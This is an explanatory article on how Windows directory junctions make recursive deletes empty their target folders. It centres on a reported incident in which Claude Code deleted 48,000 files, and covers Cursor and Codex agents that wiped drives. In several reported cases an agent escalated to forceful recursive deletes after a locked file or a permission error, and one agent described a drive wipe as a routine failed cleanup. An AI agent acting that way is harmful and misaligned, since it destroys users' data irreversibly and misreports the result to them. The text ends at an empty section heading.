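# How Windows directory junctions led Claude Code to delete 48,000 of a developer's files

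## What a Windows junction is and how deletion should treat it

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live Windows project in 103 seconds while rebuilding a test copy of it. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are folder entries that point to other folders. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian press account, relays the developer's analysis that the agent's cleanup script followed the junctions and deleted the original files in the folders they pointed to.

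A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs commands and scripts on a computer to complete a task. Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code describes a tool that reads a project's code, edits its files and runs commands. According to Anthropic's guide to how the agent works, Claude can do anything the user could do from the command line, including writing and running a new script. The model repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action. Running a whole script can be a single action. If a script deletes ten thousand files, the model decides once, when it starts the script, and the deletions then run to the end unless somebody interrupts them.

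Whether such a run is safe therefore depends on how a few lines of the script handle a folder that is not an ordinary one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the September failure to the agent treating the junctions as real folders. The mistake is easy to make because Windows also treats junctions as real folders in most respects.

### How Windows stores and follows a junction

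In NTFS, the file system Windows normally uses on its disks, a junction is a folder entry that holds no files and carries a reparse point, which makes Windows redirect a path. Microsoft explains that a reparse point contains a tag, which is a number identifying the kind of reparse point, and a block of data. For a junction, the data give the path of another folder, called the target.

Suppose `C:\mirror\data` is a junction whose target is `C:\live`, and a program opens `C:\mirror\data\prices.csv`. Windows works through the path from the left. It finds the folder `mirror`, then the entry `data` inside it, which has a reparse point with the tag for junctions. Windows replaces the part of the path it has already covered with the target's path, which is stored in the reparse data, and continues with the rest. The path is now `C:\live\prices.csv`, and Windows opens that file for the program without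 indicating that it is in a different folder from the one the program named.

The resolved path of a file is its real location, after Windows has followed every link in the path. Microsoft calls this the "final path", and its *GetFinalPathNameByHandleW function (fileapi.h)* gives an example in which `C:\tmp\mydir` is a link to `D:\yourdir`, so the final path is `D:\yourdir`. Any program can request the resolved path of a file it has opened. A program that doesn't will keep using the path it started from. In the earlier example, that path begins with `C:\mirror` even though the file is in `C:\live`.

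NTFS attaches a reparse point to a folder only if the folder is empty. The tag for junctions also belongs to a class that Microsoft calls name surrogates, which stand for some other item on the system. A folder with such a tag cannot have contents of its own, so every file that appears inside a junction belongs to the target, and a script that deletes files through the junction deletes the target's files.

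According to Microsoft's overview of file links, a junction can lead to a folder on the same drive or another drive on the same computer, but not to a file or a network folder. The target is a fixed path, so if someone moves or renames the target folder, the junction remains but leads nowhere.

The redirection is convenient for everyday work. Microsoft's *How to create and manipulate NTFS junction points*, a support article for Windows 2000, describes junctions as "transparent to programs", which means old software can read and write through them unchanged. The same transparency can mislead developers writing tools that manipulate files in bulk. Microsoft's *Reparse Points and File Operations* warns that reparse points behave differently from what most Windows developers are used to.

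### Shortcuts, hard links and symbolic links

Windows has several other ways to make one thing lead to another, and they carry different risks when a script deletes them.

The link most users know is the shortcut, a small ordinary file ending in `.lnk`. Helge Klein's *Hard Links, Soft (Symbolic) Links and Junctions in NTFS* (2009) points out that only Explorer, the Windows file manager, acts on it. A cleanup script therefore treats a shortcut like any other file and deletes it without touching its target.

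A hard link is a second name for the same file on the same drive. Neither name is the original, and deleting one leaves the contents available under the other. Hard links cannot refer to folders, so a script cannot follow one into another part of the disk.

Windows builds both junctions and symbolic links on reparse points, but a symbolic link can also point to a file or to a location on another computer. A symbolic link to a folder is as dangerous in a deletion as a junction.

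Junctions and symbolic links differ in who can create them. A standard user can make a junction that points to any folder on the system, according to *RedirectionGuard*, a Microsoft article on a Windows protection against misuse of junctions. The user needs write access to the empty folder that becomes the junction, but needs write access to the target only if the program creating the junction runs in a sandbox (limits enforced by the operating system on which files a command can change). Microsoft considered always requiring write access to the target but decided that the rule would break too many legitimate uses. Creating a symbolic link requires administrator rights or developer mode, a Windows setting for programmers.

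That difference has made junctions common on developers' machines. Git for Windows, the Windows edition of the version-control program Git, calls them a popular alternative to symbolic links for this reason. A developer can create a junction by hand with the command `mklink /j`, followed by the name of the link and the path of the target. Programs can also create junctions automatically, so a project can fill up with junctions that nobody made by hand. According to pnpm's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, tries to create symbolic links and falls back on junctions where Windows doesn't allow them.

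Junctions are useful in test copies of a project. A test copy has to look complete to the software that runs in it, but the project may include many gigabytes of data or installed packages, and copying them for every test takes time and disk space. If the copy has a junction in place of each large folder, programs can read the folder's files as if they were in the copy, and the disk holds only one set of them.

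Claude Code has a setting that creates a very similar arrangement. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code in a monorepo or large codebase* explains how to use it with worktrees, the extra working folders that Git creates for the same repository. The setting places a link in each worktree to the main copy's `node_modules`, the folder where JavaScript projects keep their installed packages, so that each worktree doesn't need its own copy. These are symbolic links, not junctions, but editing or deleting a file through one still edits or deletes the original.

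### Two versions of a recursive delete

Deleting a folder takes more than one step, because the basic Windows function for removing a folder works only on an empty one. A program has to delete the contents first. Some of the contents may be folders, which the program has to empty in turn, and so on down. The usual solution is a recursive delete, a routine that runs itself again on every folder it finds. Here is the simplest way to write one, in pseudocode:

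```
naive_delete(item):
    if item is a folder:
        for each entry in item:
            naive_delete(entry)
        remove the folder item
    else:
        delete the file item
```

This routine is correct for ordinary folders, but its test "if item is a folder" causes trouble with junctions. Windows records the properties of each entry as numeric flags. The flag for a folder is 16, and the flag for a reparse point is 1024, according to Microsoft's list of file attributes. A junction has both, so its flags add up to at least 1040. The test is true for a junction because the folder flag is present. That result is accurate, since a junction is a kind of folder, but the routine doesn't check the reparse point flag.

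The safe version reads it first:

```
safe_delete(item):
    if item has a reparse point:
        remove item itself and go no further
    else if item is a folder:
        for each entry in item:
            safe_delete(entry)
        remove the folder item
    else:
        delete the file item
```

The routine has to test for a reparse point before it tests for a folder, because a junction would pass the folder test and the routine would never reach the reparse-point test. It also has to check before it lists what is inside the item, because listing a junction's contents returns the files in its target. Microsoft's *Symbolic Link Effects on File Systems Functions* describes the behaviour for symbolic links, and junctions behave the same way here. When a program lists the folder that contains a link, Windows returns the link's own properties, but when a program opens the link in the normal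 way, Windows opens the target. The routine can therefore read the reparse-point flag on `data` from the listing of `mirror` without extra work. Once it has opened `data`, it gets a list of ordinary files whose flags don't show that they belong to another folder.

According to the same Microsoft page, if a program asks Windows to delete a path that ends in a symbolic link to a file, Windows deletes the link and leaves the target alone. This protection covers only the last part of the path. In `C:\mirror\data\prices.csv`, the last part is an ordinary file and the junction is in the middle, so Windows follows the junction and deletes the file.

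To remove a junction itself, a program can use the same function that removes an empty folder. According to Microsoft's documentation, when the function is given a junction, it removes the link and leaves the target alone, even if the target contains files. The safe routine therefore needs only the extra test, not a special tool. According to a comment in the source code of the programming language Rust, its folder-deleting routine should likewise remove only the link and never recurse into the target.

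Not every reparse point is a link. Microsoft once used them to mark files that an archiving system had moved to tape. A stricter routine would also read the tag, which Microsoft makes available in the same folder listing, and treat only name surrogates as links. Checking only for a reparse point is still enough to avoid data loss. If a routine using this check reaches a folder that has a reparse point and real contents of its own, it tries to remove the folder without emptying it, and Windows refuses because the folder is not empty. The cleanup fails with an error, but the files are still there.

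### What each version leaves on disk

Take two folders and three files. The folder `C:\live` holds the originals. The folder `C:\mirror` is a test copy with one file of its own and a junction back to the originals:

```
C:\live
    prices.csv
    trades.csv
C:\mirror
    settings.txt
    data  ->  junction to C:\live
```

A developer wants to rebuild the copy and runs a script to delete `C:\mirror`.

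`naive_delete` lists `C:\mirror` and finds `settings.txt` and `data`. It deletes `settings.txt`, finds that `data` is a folder, and calls itself on `C:\mirror\data`. Windows redirects that request to `C:\live` and returns its contents, `prices.csv` and `trades.csv`. The routine deletes `C:\mirror\data\prices.csv`, which resolves to `C:\live\prices.csv`, and then deletes `trades.csv` in the same way. It then removes the junction, `data`, and finally `C:\mirror`, which is now empty.

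With `safe_delete`, the routine deletes `settings.txt` in the same way. When it reaches `data`, it finds the reparse point and removes the junction without listing `C:\live`. Then it removes `C:\mirror`.

| Item | After `naive_delete` | After `safe_delete` |
|---|---|---|
| `C:\mirror` | gone | gone |
| `C:\mirror\settings.txt` | gone | gone |
| `C:\mirror\data` (junction) | gone | gone |
| `C:\live` | still there, but empty | still there |
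| `C:\live\prices.csv` | gone | still there |
| `C:\live\trades.csv` | gone | still there |

In both cases `C:\mirror` is gone, as the developer wanted, so checking only that folder afterwards would not reveal the difference. The naive run may also finish without an error. Every path in its log would begin with `C:\mirror`, so a safeguard that compared the text of each path with the folder to be deleted would have allowed every deletion. A safeguard that compared resolved paths would have stopped at `C:\live\prices.csv`.

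File permissions would not normally have prevented the deletion, because the same account usually owns both a developer's test copy and the originals. Microsoft's article on RedirectionGuard describes a related case in which the permissions do differ. A Windows service with the highest privileges empties its temporary folder, `C:\MyService`, after an ordinary user has replaced that folder with a junction to `C:\Windows\System32`. The service then deletes system files that the user had no permission to delete. In this case the junction is the folder the service set out to clean, which is why `safe_delete` tests the item it starts from as well as the entries inside. A bug report for the build tool CMake contains a small test of the same situation.

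Removing a junction and emptying its target are therefore separate operations. A developer can recreate a removed junction with one `mklink` command. Emptying the target deletes the files themselves, so getting them back requires a backup or some kind of recovery. Microsoft's Windows 2000 article already told users never to delete a junction with a tool that works through folders recursively, because such a tool acts on the target and everything below it.

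Either operation can happen without the other. `safe_delete` removes the junction and leaves the target's contents in place. A script that deletes every file it can reach but leaves folder entries alone would remove all the files from the target folders and keep the junctions. According to the developer's analysis, as Antipov relays it, the September script did not delete the junctions themselves.

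## Junction bugs in ordinary software before coding agents

Programmers have been writing recursive deletes that empty a junction's target since Windows 2000, the first version of Windows with junctions. In *Explorer.exe Still Shows Files on a Mounted Volume After Being Deleted*, a support article for Windows 2000, Microsoft confirmed an early example in its own software. The problem involved mounted volumes. A mounted volume is a whole disk that appears as a folder on another disk, and Windows marks that folder with the same reparse tag as a junction. A user who deleted the folder in Explorer could still open the files through the disk's own drive letter, and might conclude that only the link was gone. When the user then emptied the Recycle Bin, Explorer permanently deleted the files. If the Recycle Bin was switched off or too small, Explorer deleted them immediately.

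In its Windows 2000 article, Microsoft told users to keep recursive tools such as Explorer and the command `del /s` away from junctions. It also listed separate utilities for removing a junction and recommended file permissions that prevent accidental deletion of the target. The command `rmdir` was already safer, because removing a junction with it did not affect the files in the target, according to Microsoft's *Authenticated Users May Be Able to Delete Sysvol Junctions on Windows 2000 Domain Controllers*.

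Explorer still had the problem in Windows XP. In the forum thread *Junction linked folder deleting*, a user of the file manager Total Commander found that deleting a junction by Explorer's method removed the files in the target folder but left the folder itself. On the mailing list of the version-control program Subversion, Adam Aulick complained that "practically no windows executables can tell the difference" between a link and a regular folder. His message appears in Kadel-Garcia (2006), *NTFS Junction points (symlinks) within the working copy*.

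A program can also delete a link it should have kept. Mackall (2009), in *avoid deleting symbolically linked directories on windows*, quotes Henrik Stuart's description of such a case in Mercurial, another version-control program. After deleting files, Mercurial removed the folders above them one at a time and relied on Windows to block the removal of the first folder that wasn't empty. Windows allows a junction to be removed even when the folder it points to contains files, so Mercurial could delete the link through which the user had opened the whole project.

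### Junctions in every user's folder

Later versions of Windows put junctions in every user's home folder to redirect old programs from former locations, such as `Documents and Settings`, to the new ones. Microsoft expected that programs that don't recognise junctions might loop forever when working through folders recursively. For instance, the junction `Application Data` sits inside a user's `Local` folder and leads back to `Local`, so such a program could keep entering the same folder. To prevent this, Microsoft let programs pass through these junctions to a known path but denied them permission to list the contents.

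The permissions stop only programs without special rights. UrBackup's *Python on Windows issues* (2014) describes a backup program that runs as a Windows service with the highest privileges, so the permissions did not stop it. Its Python script followed the loop until the path reached the limit of about 32,000 characters. Holmquist (2015), in *os.walk always follows Windows junctions*, reported the same behaviour to Python's developers with a listing in which `Application Data` repeatedly appears inside itself.

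Similar reports exist for many other development tools. ClusterCat (2015), in *path/filepath*, found that the Go programming language's standard routine for working through folders entered junctions. *Gradle Delete task follows NTFS junction points when followSymlinks=false* reports that the build tool Gradle's Delete task followed junctions even when explicitly set not to follow symbolic links. In August 2025, Java's developers were still reviewing a change to how Java classifies junctions. According to the change, as quoted by Döbler (2025) in *BasicFileAttributes.isDirectory and isOther return true for NTFS directory junctions*, Java had classified a junction as an ordinary folder even when the program asked it not to follow links. In an example from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, listing a junction recursively returned all the files in the target before the change and only the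 junction itself afterwards.

These bugs last partly because many programmers never knowingly encounter a junction. In Apache's *Ant doesn't detect windows junctions as symlinks*, a 2022 discussion about another build tool, one participant had no idea how widely people use junctions. Maarten Coene, a longtime Windows user, replied that they had never come up until npm, a package installer for JavaScript, created some. Junctions can also be hard to see. The Windows 2000 version of the `dir` command labelled them, but in Microsoft's *Viewing Junctions with 'dir'* (2010), a member of the PowerShell team had to modify a system file to get the same information from PowerShell, Microsoft's newer command line.

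### The Blender add-on bug

The best-documented loss among these cases happened in Blender, a free 3D graphics program that supports add-ons written in Python. An extension for the code editor VS Code places a junction in Blender's add-on folder that leads to the developer's project. Blender can then load the working files directly, so the developer doesn't have to copy them after every change.

The Blender bug report *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked when loadin preferences from previous version* concerns Blender 3.2.1 on Windows 10. When a user starts a new version for the first time, Blender offers a "Load 3.0 Settings" button that copies the older version's preferences and add-ons. In the reported case, each version's add-on folder contained a junction to the same project, and clicking the button reduced every file in that project to 0 bytes.

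Blender was copying files, not deleting them, using `shutil.copytree`, a Python function that copies a folder and everything in it. The source was `3.0\scripts\addons\myaddon` and the destination was `3.2\scripts\addons\myaddon`, but both resolved to the same path. A program that opens a file to overwrite it normally empties it first, so Blender probably emptied each file just before reading it. According to Python's official *shutil* documentation, copying a single file should stop with an error if the source and destination are the same file, but that check evidently did not catch the problem in Blender.

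Blender's developers took about ten months to trace the cause. The person who reported the bug first described the links as symbolic links, and the developers could not reproduce the loss. One of them was not on Windows and tested on Linux. The reporter then discovered that the VS Code extension created junctions, partly because symbolic links require higher permissions, and corrected the instructions to use `mklink /J`. In the meantime, a second user had lost two weeks of Git commits (saved versions). That user recovered them from the repository's object database, the part of the `.git` folder that stores file contents and history, because the copy had left it intact.

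In Python's *shutil.copytree doesn't seem to understand NTFS junctions, can truncates files when tricked* (2023), Blender's developers reported the fault to Python once they had a reliable test. They then lowered the priority of their own report because they saw little to fix in Blender.

Blender's button for removing an add-on called Python's recursive delete, which raised an error when given a link, so Blender only disabled the add-on. By then, Python's developers had updated the delete function to recognise junctions but had not done the same for the copy function.

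### Why a test for symbolic links can miss a junction

Many of these bugs occurred in programs that did check for links. Consider a Python script with this logic:

```
if os.path.islink(path):
    remove the link
else if os.path.isdir(path):
    delete everything inside, then the folder
```

The script looks like a safe recursive delete, with the link test in the right place. But for a junction, `os.path.islink` returns False and `os.path.isdir` returns True, so the script enters the target and deletes its files.

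The cause is that Windows and Python classify links differently. Windows distinguishes symbolic links from junctions by the reparse tag. Python describes each file with a set of properties modelled on Unix, in which one value means "symbolic link". A 2019 change to Python, *Normalise handling of reparse points on Windows*, kept the rule that only an actual symbolic link gets this value. `islink` looks for that value and does not check for the junction tag.

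Python's developers did this deliberately. When Holmquist proposed a patch in 2016 to count junctions as links, Python's test suite already checked that `islink` returns False for a junction. Eryk Sun, who helps sort Python's bug reports, later explained the reasoning in Holmquist's thread. If `islink` returns True, a program can safely read the link's target and create an identical symbolic link elsewhere. Doing this with a junction isn't always safe. When a path leads to another computer, for example, that computer resolves the junctions in it, whereas the user's computer resolves the symbolic links. A symbolic link made from a junction could therefore lead to a different place from the original junction.

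This is a good argument about copying, but Sun recommended treating junctions like symbolic links when deleting a folder tree. A single yes-or-no test can't serve both purposes, and a programmer who reads only the name `islink` has no reason to suspect that it excludes junctions, the most common kind of folder link on some Windows machines.

Python now has a second test, `os.path.isjunction`, which reads the reparse tag and returns True if it is the one for junctions. *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction*, a change from November 2022, introduced the function, which is available from version 3.12, according to Python's *os.path* documentation. A script written for an older version, or by somebody who learned from older examples, is unlikely to use it.

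According to the same documentation, `os.path.realpath`, which returns a resolved path, has followed junctions on Windows only since Python 3.8. In 2014 UrBackup found that it did not return a junction's target, so a Python script that compared resolved paths before deleting could have missed the redirection then too.

### What common tools do with a junction

Whether a recursive delete is safe on Windows depends on the tool and often on its version. The Command Prompt's `rmdir /S /Q` is one of the more dependable commands. In the 2019 bug report on the build tool CMake, it removed only the link, whether it was run on the junction itself or on a folder containing the junction. CMake's own `remove_directory` command emptied the target when run on the junction. When run on the containing folder, it removed the link and left the target alone, but then failed with an error. Running it again succeeded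 because the junction was gone.

Evidence is mixed on whether `del /s`, which deletes matching files in a folder and its subfolders, also deletes files through junctions. Microsoft said that in Windows 2000 the command would affect a junction's target. In the thread *windows del command behavior wrt junction points*, a programmer complained that `del /s` would not enter a junction to delete files there. If the only matching files were behind the junction, the command reported that it could not find any.

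In PowerShell, `rmdir` is another name for `Remove-Item`, not the Command Prompt command `rmdir`, as the command reference tldr notes. In a console log from September 2014, brianlow's *rmdir deletes children through junction*, the user created a junction called `dest` and typed `rmdir dest`. PowerShell warned that it would remove all the children of `dest` and, when the user agreed, required the `-Force` option. According to the log's title, `rmdir` deleted the children through the junction.

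An answer in Mastacheata's later thread, *powershell remove junction*, describes the problem as "fixed" in PowerShell 5, using quotation marks because `Remove-Item` still needed `-Force` and still displayed the warning about children. That warning doesn't show whether the files in the target are at risk. Reports on newer versions conflict. In *delete children directories in powershell including symlinks*, one user wrote that version 6 had fixed a failure to delete symbolic links to folders, but another still encountered it in version 7.

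Until version 3.8, Python's `shutil.rmtree`, the standard function for deleting a folder tree, deleted the contents of a junction's target before removing the junction. Sun (2021) closed the corresponding bug report, *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*, because the function now handled junctions like symbolic links.

`os.walk`, which lists a folder tree so that a script can process each file, did not get the same fix. Its `followlinks` option is off by default, but `os.walk` enters junctions anyway because it relies on `islink`. Jim Carroll confirmed the behaviour in Python 3.8, and Holmquist's report was still open when Python moved to a new bug tracker in 2022. A script that deletes each file `os.walk` returns can therefore empty a junction's target, even on a version of Python whose `rmtree` would not touch it.

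In 2024 Python's *Partially fix shutil.rmtree() recursion error on deep trees* added a mode to `os.walk` that treats symbolic links and junctions as files and does not enter them. The mode is private, meaning only Python's own library is supposed to use it. *Make `os._walk_symlinks_as_files` public* proposed opening it to everyone. According to the proposal, a newer function, `pathlib.Path.walk`, already uses the mode, so programmers who know to choose that function can get the safer behaviour.

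A bug in .NET, Microsoft's platform for building applications, made the `Directory.Delete` function fail when it recursively deleted a folder containing a junction. The function removed the junction without touching the target's files, but then reported an error and left the parent folder behind. The original bug report reproduced this on .NET Framework 4.8 and .NET 6. Copilot (2026), *Fix Directory.Delete(path, recursive: true) failing on directories containing junctions*, pull request 124830 in the dotnet/runtime repository, explains the cause. Junctions and mounted volumes share a reparse tag, so .NET first tried to detach every junction as if it were a mounted volume. That always failed, and .NET kept the error even after it had removed the junction. The fix, merged on 28 February 2026, discards the error if the removal succeeds and adds a test that the target's contents survive. GitHub's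 coding agent Copilot wrote the code, and human developers reviewed it.

| Tool | Treatment of a junction | Version or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command Prompt `rmdir /s /q` | removes the junction, keeps the target's files | tests from 2019 | CMake |
| Command Prompt `del /s` | does not enter the junction, according to one user | version not given; Microsoft warned of the opposite for Windows 2000 | *windows del command behavior wrt junction points* |
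| PowerShell `Remove-Item` | could delete the target's files; asks for `-Force` | 2014; reportedly "fixed" in version 5 | brianlow, Mastacheata |
| Python `shutil.rmtree` | deletes the target's files | before 3.8 | Python |
| Python `shutil.rmtree` | removes the junction, keeps the target's files | 3.8 and later | Python |
| Python `os.walk` | enters the junction even with `followlinks` off | confirmed in 3.8, still open in 2022 | Holmquist |
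| Python `os.path.islink` | returns False | current documentation | Python |
| Python `os.path.isjunction` | returns True | 3.12 and later | Python |
| .NET `Directory.Delete`, recursive | removes the junction, keeps the target's files; reported an error before the fix | fix merged February 2026 | Copilot |

A command's name is a poor guide to how it will treat a junction. Anyone who deletes folders with other common tools, such as Node's `fs.rm` or Git Bash's `rm`, should first test the installed version on a throwaway junction.

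### Junctions as a security weakness

Attackers can exploit the same mistake. The American non-profit MITRE has listed it in its public catalogue of software weaknesses since 2022. The entry, *CWE-1386*, covers programs that open a file or folder without properly preventing a junction or mounted volume from redirecting them to a place outside the area they should control.

That wording would fit an ordinary cleanup script that deletes files outside a test copy, but MITRE's explanation and examples concern programs that have more rights than the person using them. In one example, a privileged service let attackers delete files through a junction and eventually run their own code with the highest privileges on the machine. MITRE advises that such programs check for links before they act, for instance with `dir /al /s /b`, which lists them. It adds that the check and the file operation should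 be a single step, because an attacker could otherwise swap a folder for a junction between the two. A developer cleaning up a private test copy faces no such attacker, so a plain check before deleting gives most of the benefit.

In 2024 Microsoft published 42 vulnerabilities in which an attacker could redirect a file path, and 32 of them relied on junctions that the attacker had created. In the other 10, the attacker could control the path in some other way or the service was acting under the attacker's own account. Microsoft says path redirection was once the second most common source of the Windows cases its security team handled.

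Microsoft responded with RedirectionGuard, a protection in Windows 11 that stops programs from following certain junctions. When someone creates or changes a junction, Windows records whether their account had administrator rights, in a hidden part of the entry that only administrators can alter. Windows then blocks a program from following the junction if the program has opted in to RedirectionGuard and an account without administrator rights created the junction. It lets the program through if an administrator created the junction, or if there is no record because the junction is older than the protection.

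Microsoft made RedirectionGuard optional to avoid breaking programs that depend on junctions. It first enabled the protection for Windows services with a history of these vulnerabilities, including the service that installs software. For these services, the rule distinguishes safe junctions from dangerous ones fairly well. An ordinary user can no longer make such a service delete system files by planting a junction in its temporary folder.

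When a script runs under a developer's own account, the program running it, such as Python or PowerShell, would have to opt in first. Microsoft also describes the threat as an attacker who uses a service's rights to do something the attacker's own account can't. A script that empties the developer's folders does only what the developer's account already allows, so it crosses no Windows security boundary.

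Opting in would not solve the problem either, because RedirectionGuard checks who made a junction, regardless of what a program is about to do with it. If a developer creates the junction `C:\mirror\data` from a command prompt with administrator rights, Windows trusts it, and a script running in an opted-in program can still follow it and delete `C:\live\prices.csv`. If the developer creates the junction from an ordinary account, Windows blocks the deletion but also blocks the program from reading `prices.csv` through the test copy, which was the reason for making the junction.

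## Coding agents and lost files on Windows, 2025 to August 2026

In 2026, Windows users of several coding agents reported that the agent had deleted much of a drive during a small job, such as removing a temporary folder. In most cases where the command is known, it was supposed to delete one folder but started at the root of the drive, the top-level folder that contains everything else. A delete that follows a junction instead starts in the right folder and leaves it through a link. Of the faults described here, only one, in Claude Code's own cleanup code, certainly involved junctions.

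### Nested quotation marks in Cursor's commands

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. On 28 July 2026 its agent finished converting Excel files on a Windows machine and tried to delete the temporary folder it had used. The user, Aleksey_Nm, published the exact command in *[Windows] Agent Shell* (2026):

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

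| Part of the command | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `cmd /c` | start the Command Prompt, run the text that follows and exit |
| the outer pair of `"` | keep that text together as one command |
| `rmdir /s /q` | delete a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation |
| `\"` before and after the path | put quotation marks around the path, inside the outer pair |
| `d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect` | name the folder to delete |

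The command ran for 41 seconds, during which the drive's change journal, NTFS's log of file changes, recorded about 210,000 deletions. Little survived on the D: drive except files that running programs had locked. The temporary folder also survived, probably because the command was running inside it and Windows doesn't remove a folder that a program is using as its current folder. The agent treated the result as an ordinary failed cleanup, although the error messages listed `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`, which are unrelated to the temporary folder.

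Aleksey_Nm blamed a backslash before a closing quotation mark. This can cause errors on Windows, where many programs read `\"` as a quotation mark within the text and so miss the end of a path like `"D:\folder\"`. But the folder path in this command doesn't end in a backslash. The backslashes before the quotation marks are there because many programming languages write a quotation mark inside quoted text as `\"`.

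A Cursor staff member replied that the quoting had caused the deletion and that the company already knew of the pattern. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* (Cuckoo_guo, 2026) describes an attempt to delete one folder that started deleting from the root of the D: drive. Staff replied there that some combinations of quotation marks between PowerShell and the Command Prompt can reduce the path to the drive root.

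PowerShell's rules suggest how this happens. Inside quoted text, PowerShell uses a backtick to mark a quotation mark that belongs to the text, and treats a backslash as an ordinary character. If Cursor passed the July command to PowerShell first, PowerShell would have ended the quoted text at the second quotation mark, just after `/q \`, and passed on the path separately. The Command Prompt would then have run this:

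```
rmdir /s /q \ d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\
```

`rmdir` accepts several folders at once, and a backslash on its own means the root of the current drive. The command would therefore delete the contents of D: first and then the temporary folder. This is a reconstruction, since nobody published a record of what each program received, but the error messages fit it. Their paths start with a backslash and have no drive letter, as they would if `rmdir` had started from `\`.

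The same sign appears in a report from six weeks earlier, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* (2026). On 15 June a Windows user asked Cursor's agent to move a project folder from the Desktop to drive D:. After the move succeeded, the agent tried to remove the empty original using a command with the same nested quotation marks, and deleted about 200 GB from drive C:. The output was a 95 KB list (approximately) of files that Windows had refused to delete, with paths beginning `\PROGRA~1`. Deleting one empty folder would not produce this list. The agent had also joined a second command to the first with a semicolon, which works in PowerShell but not in the Command Prompt.

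The user backed up Cursor's data folder before reinstalling Windows, so the command and its output survive. In its reasoning, also in the backup, the agent blamed the deletion of the root folder on a problem with quotation marks. Cursor's staff again said the behaviour was known. The general cause of these cases is well established, and only the exact way the commands were parsed remains uncertain.

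Wrapping the command in `cmd` runs the Command Prompt's `rmdir`, which is more dependable than `Remove-Item`, the command PowerShell runs for plain `rmdir`. But it also adds the second layer of quotation marks that went wrong here.

In several reports, Cursor's agent ran `rmdir` only after something else had failed. *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data* describes an agent that switched from `Remove-Item` to `rmdir` because a program was using a file in the folder. The user lost their Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. In *Agent wiped D*, the agent could not delete a downloaded program because it was still running, so it ran `rmdir`, and about 80 GB disappeared from drive D:. The user in *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* had typed only "sync". After a permission problem, the agent ran `rd`, a shorter name for `rmdir`, with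 administrator rights and the same nested quotation marks.

A locked file can lead an agent to try again with a more forceful command. In these cases, the first command failed without doing harm, and the second got past the obstacle but deleted the wrong things.

Other characters may cause similar problems. In *Critical incident*, a user lost a Documents folder after a chain of commands that looked like an ordinary copy but ended in `rmdir /s /q`. Cursor's staff pointed to the square brackets and parentheses in the folder names, which PowerShell and the Command Prompt handle inconsistently. This explanation is plausible, but the staff did not show which character had changed the target.

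### A Codex cleanup with an uncertain cause

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has produced a similar report with weaker evidence. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Windows 10 user describes a cleanup that was supposed to remove a small test folder called `qa,comma`. Codex ran this command through PowerShell:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
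```

The command ran for about 14 seconds and timed out. The project folder was still there, but almost everything in it was gone.

The user hypothesized that the folder name was lost as the command passed through PowerShell and the Command Prompt, so `rmdir` received a single dot, which means the current folder. This would explain why the project folder itself remained, since Windows can empty the current folder but not remove it. It would also explain the running time, because deleting a small test folder should be almost instant. But the user inferred this from the running time and the missing files, and had no record of what `rmdir` received. An OpenAI representative passed the report on for investigation and did not confirm a cause.

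The nested quotation marks are the same as in Cursor's commands, which suggests another explanation. Under PowerShell's rules, `rmdir` would have received a lone backslash and started at the root of E:, the drive that held the project. Files outside the project should then have disappeared too, at least until the timeout. The user doesn't mention such losses or say whether the rest of the drive was intact. Checking the other folders on E: would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

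A follow-up post in the same thread gives an early warning about junctions. Under its temporary safety rules for Codex users, the agent must refuse a recursive delete if the target contains symbolic links, junctions or other reparse points.

### Codex users who lost whole drives

Since March 2026, about a dozen people have reported larger losses in another thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The first poster lost more than 370 GB and the second about 700 GB. Several had asked Codex to delete or tidy something. One asked it to remove temporary folders after a deployment and lost the contents of the C: drive. Another asked it to clean up a project folder and lost documents, music and program settings, but restored everything from a backup in about six hours.

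The first poster blamed the Codex app for Windows, because Codex had never deleted anything unexpected when it ran inside other editors. A later poster lost the contents of drive F: while using Codex inside the editor WebStorm, so the app can't explain every case. Many of the posters had switched on Full Access, which lifts Codex's usual restrictions on which files it can change, but one reported a similar loss under the default permissions. OpenAI's staff escalated the thread and later wrote that they were working to improve Codex on Windows, but they did not give a cause in the thread.

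These cases are hard to diagnose partly because the deletions destroyed evidence. The first poster could not supply logs because the chat history was deleted too. Without the commands, nobody can tell whether these cases share the quotation-mark problem or have several causes. The same uncertainty applies to *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), in which a user reported that Google's coding agent Antigravity had wiped drive C: on a Windows 11 laptop on 21 July.

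One post in the Codex thread may involve junctions. The user had "mapped" the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders from drive C: to drive D:, which had more space. Codex had downloaded the PowerShell source code to C:, and the user asked it to move the code to D:. After several failed attempts, Codex reported that it could no longer find Git. The desktop icons had also vanished. After a restart, free space on D: had risen from about 180 GB to about 420 GB, so some 240 GB of files were gone.

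The word "mapped" could describe two arrangements. The user may have changed the location of Downloads in the folder's properties, in which case Windows stores `D:\Downloads` as a setting and gives that path to programs that ask for the Downloads folder. A recursive delete on C: would not reach D: through this setting. Alternatively, the user may have replaced `C:\Users\myuser\Downloads` with a junction to `D:\Downloads`. A delete that started in the user's folder on C: and followed junctions would then have emptied `D:\Downloads` too.

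The user also lost game files, textures and source code, and the disappearance of Git suggests that the deletion reached installed programs. This pattern of losses looks more like a delete from the root of a drive than one that only passed through a few personal folders, though both could have happened. The post doesn't include the command, so the cause is unknown, and a junction is only one possible cause.

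### The worktree bug in Claude Code

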